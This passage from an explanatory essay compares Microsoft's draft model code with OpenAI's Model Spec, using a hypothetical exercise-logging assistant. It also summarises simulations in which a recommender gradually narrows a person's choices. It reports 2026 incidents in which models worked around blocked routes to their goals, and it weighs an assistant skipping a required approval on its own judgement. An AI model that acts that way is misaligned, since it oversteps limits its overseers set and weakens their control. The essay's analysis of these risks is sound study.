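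Both codes should lead E to leave the log unchanged when the walker has a broken ankle. Under Microsoft's code, E would miss the target because the only way to reach it breaks a rule. Under OpenAI's, E should also understand that the service is meant to keep the walker healthy, not to produce a number in a file.

The two codes could lead E to act differently when following a rule would have a bad result. Suppose Ana is driving to meet the walker, the path floods, and the walker doesn't answer E's request for approval to warn her. Under Microsoft's code, E would follow the approval rule and let Ana arrive at a flooded path. Under OpenAI's, E might decide that the service would want it to send the warning, unless the approval rule counted as a firm boundary. The danger is that E could use similar reasoning to conclude that the service would want it to email Ana about a missed target. The service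 can avoid much of this problem if it anticipates the need for urgent warnings and writes an exception for them.

Microsoft's rule fits the break-ins of 2026 well, because several of the models kept going after an honest way to reach their goal was blocked. But a model can follow the rule only if it recognises that it is working around something, and some of those models believed they had permission.

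Neither code shows how models behave. Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training, and according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the difficult cases unexplained. This is a serious weakness in a code that relies on judgement, because a model needs examples of hard cases to learn how to judge them.

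### How a faithful system can narrow choice

OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this is not enough, because a system can change what people intend. The paper illustrates this with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options.

In the first simulation, the options give 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so each averages one point. The person picks at random 10,000 times while a program keeps a running estimate of each option's value. With no bias, each option would look best 25% of the time. The actual shares are 23%, 28%, 31% and 18%, because lucky and unlucky runs distort the estimates for the riskier options.

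Next, Mitelut and colleagues let the person's own values drift at random, and the person still chose all four options about equally often. Then they added a program that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable and let it nudge how much the person valued each option. The nudge was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

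A small nudge can matter this much because random changes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of equal size, a value typically ends up about 100 steps from where it started. A constant push 1/200 the size of a step, applied each time, moves it 50 steps in one direction. In the simulation, the program also recommends an option more often as its value rises, which strengthens the effect.

Something similar could happen to the walker. She starts out enjoying swimming, cycling and walks with Ana about equally. E suggests a few more walks because the last ones went well, and she comes to like them more. After a year she has given up swimming and cycling, though E never deceived her or ignored her wishes.

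The simulation shows that this is possible, but not that it is likely. It leaves out boredom and friends with other ideas, either of which could push the walker back towards variety. The walker also earned more in total with the program than without it, so they lost something only if having options is valuable in itself.

Mitelut and colleagues want systems to weigh the loss of human agency separately from people's approval, possibly so heavily that no benefit could outweigh it. OpenAI's Spec goes some way towards this. One of its five values is human agency, which it explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mitelut and colleagues would also leave more and more of the weighing to AI systems, since people may not notice what they are losing, but that would hand those systems another decision.

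A simpler remedy worked in the simulations, where a hard limit on how far the program could shift an option's value kept the person choosing among all four. Nobody can measure the walker's values that directly, but the service could cap the share of E's suggestions that go to any one activity. It could also check once a year whether she still does as many different things as similar people who don't use E.
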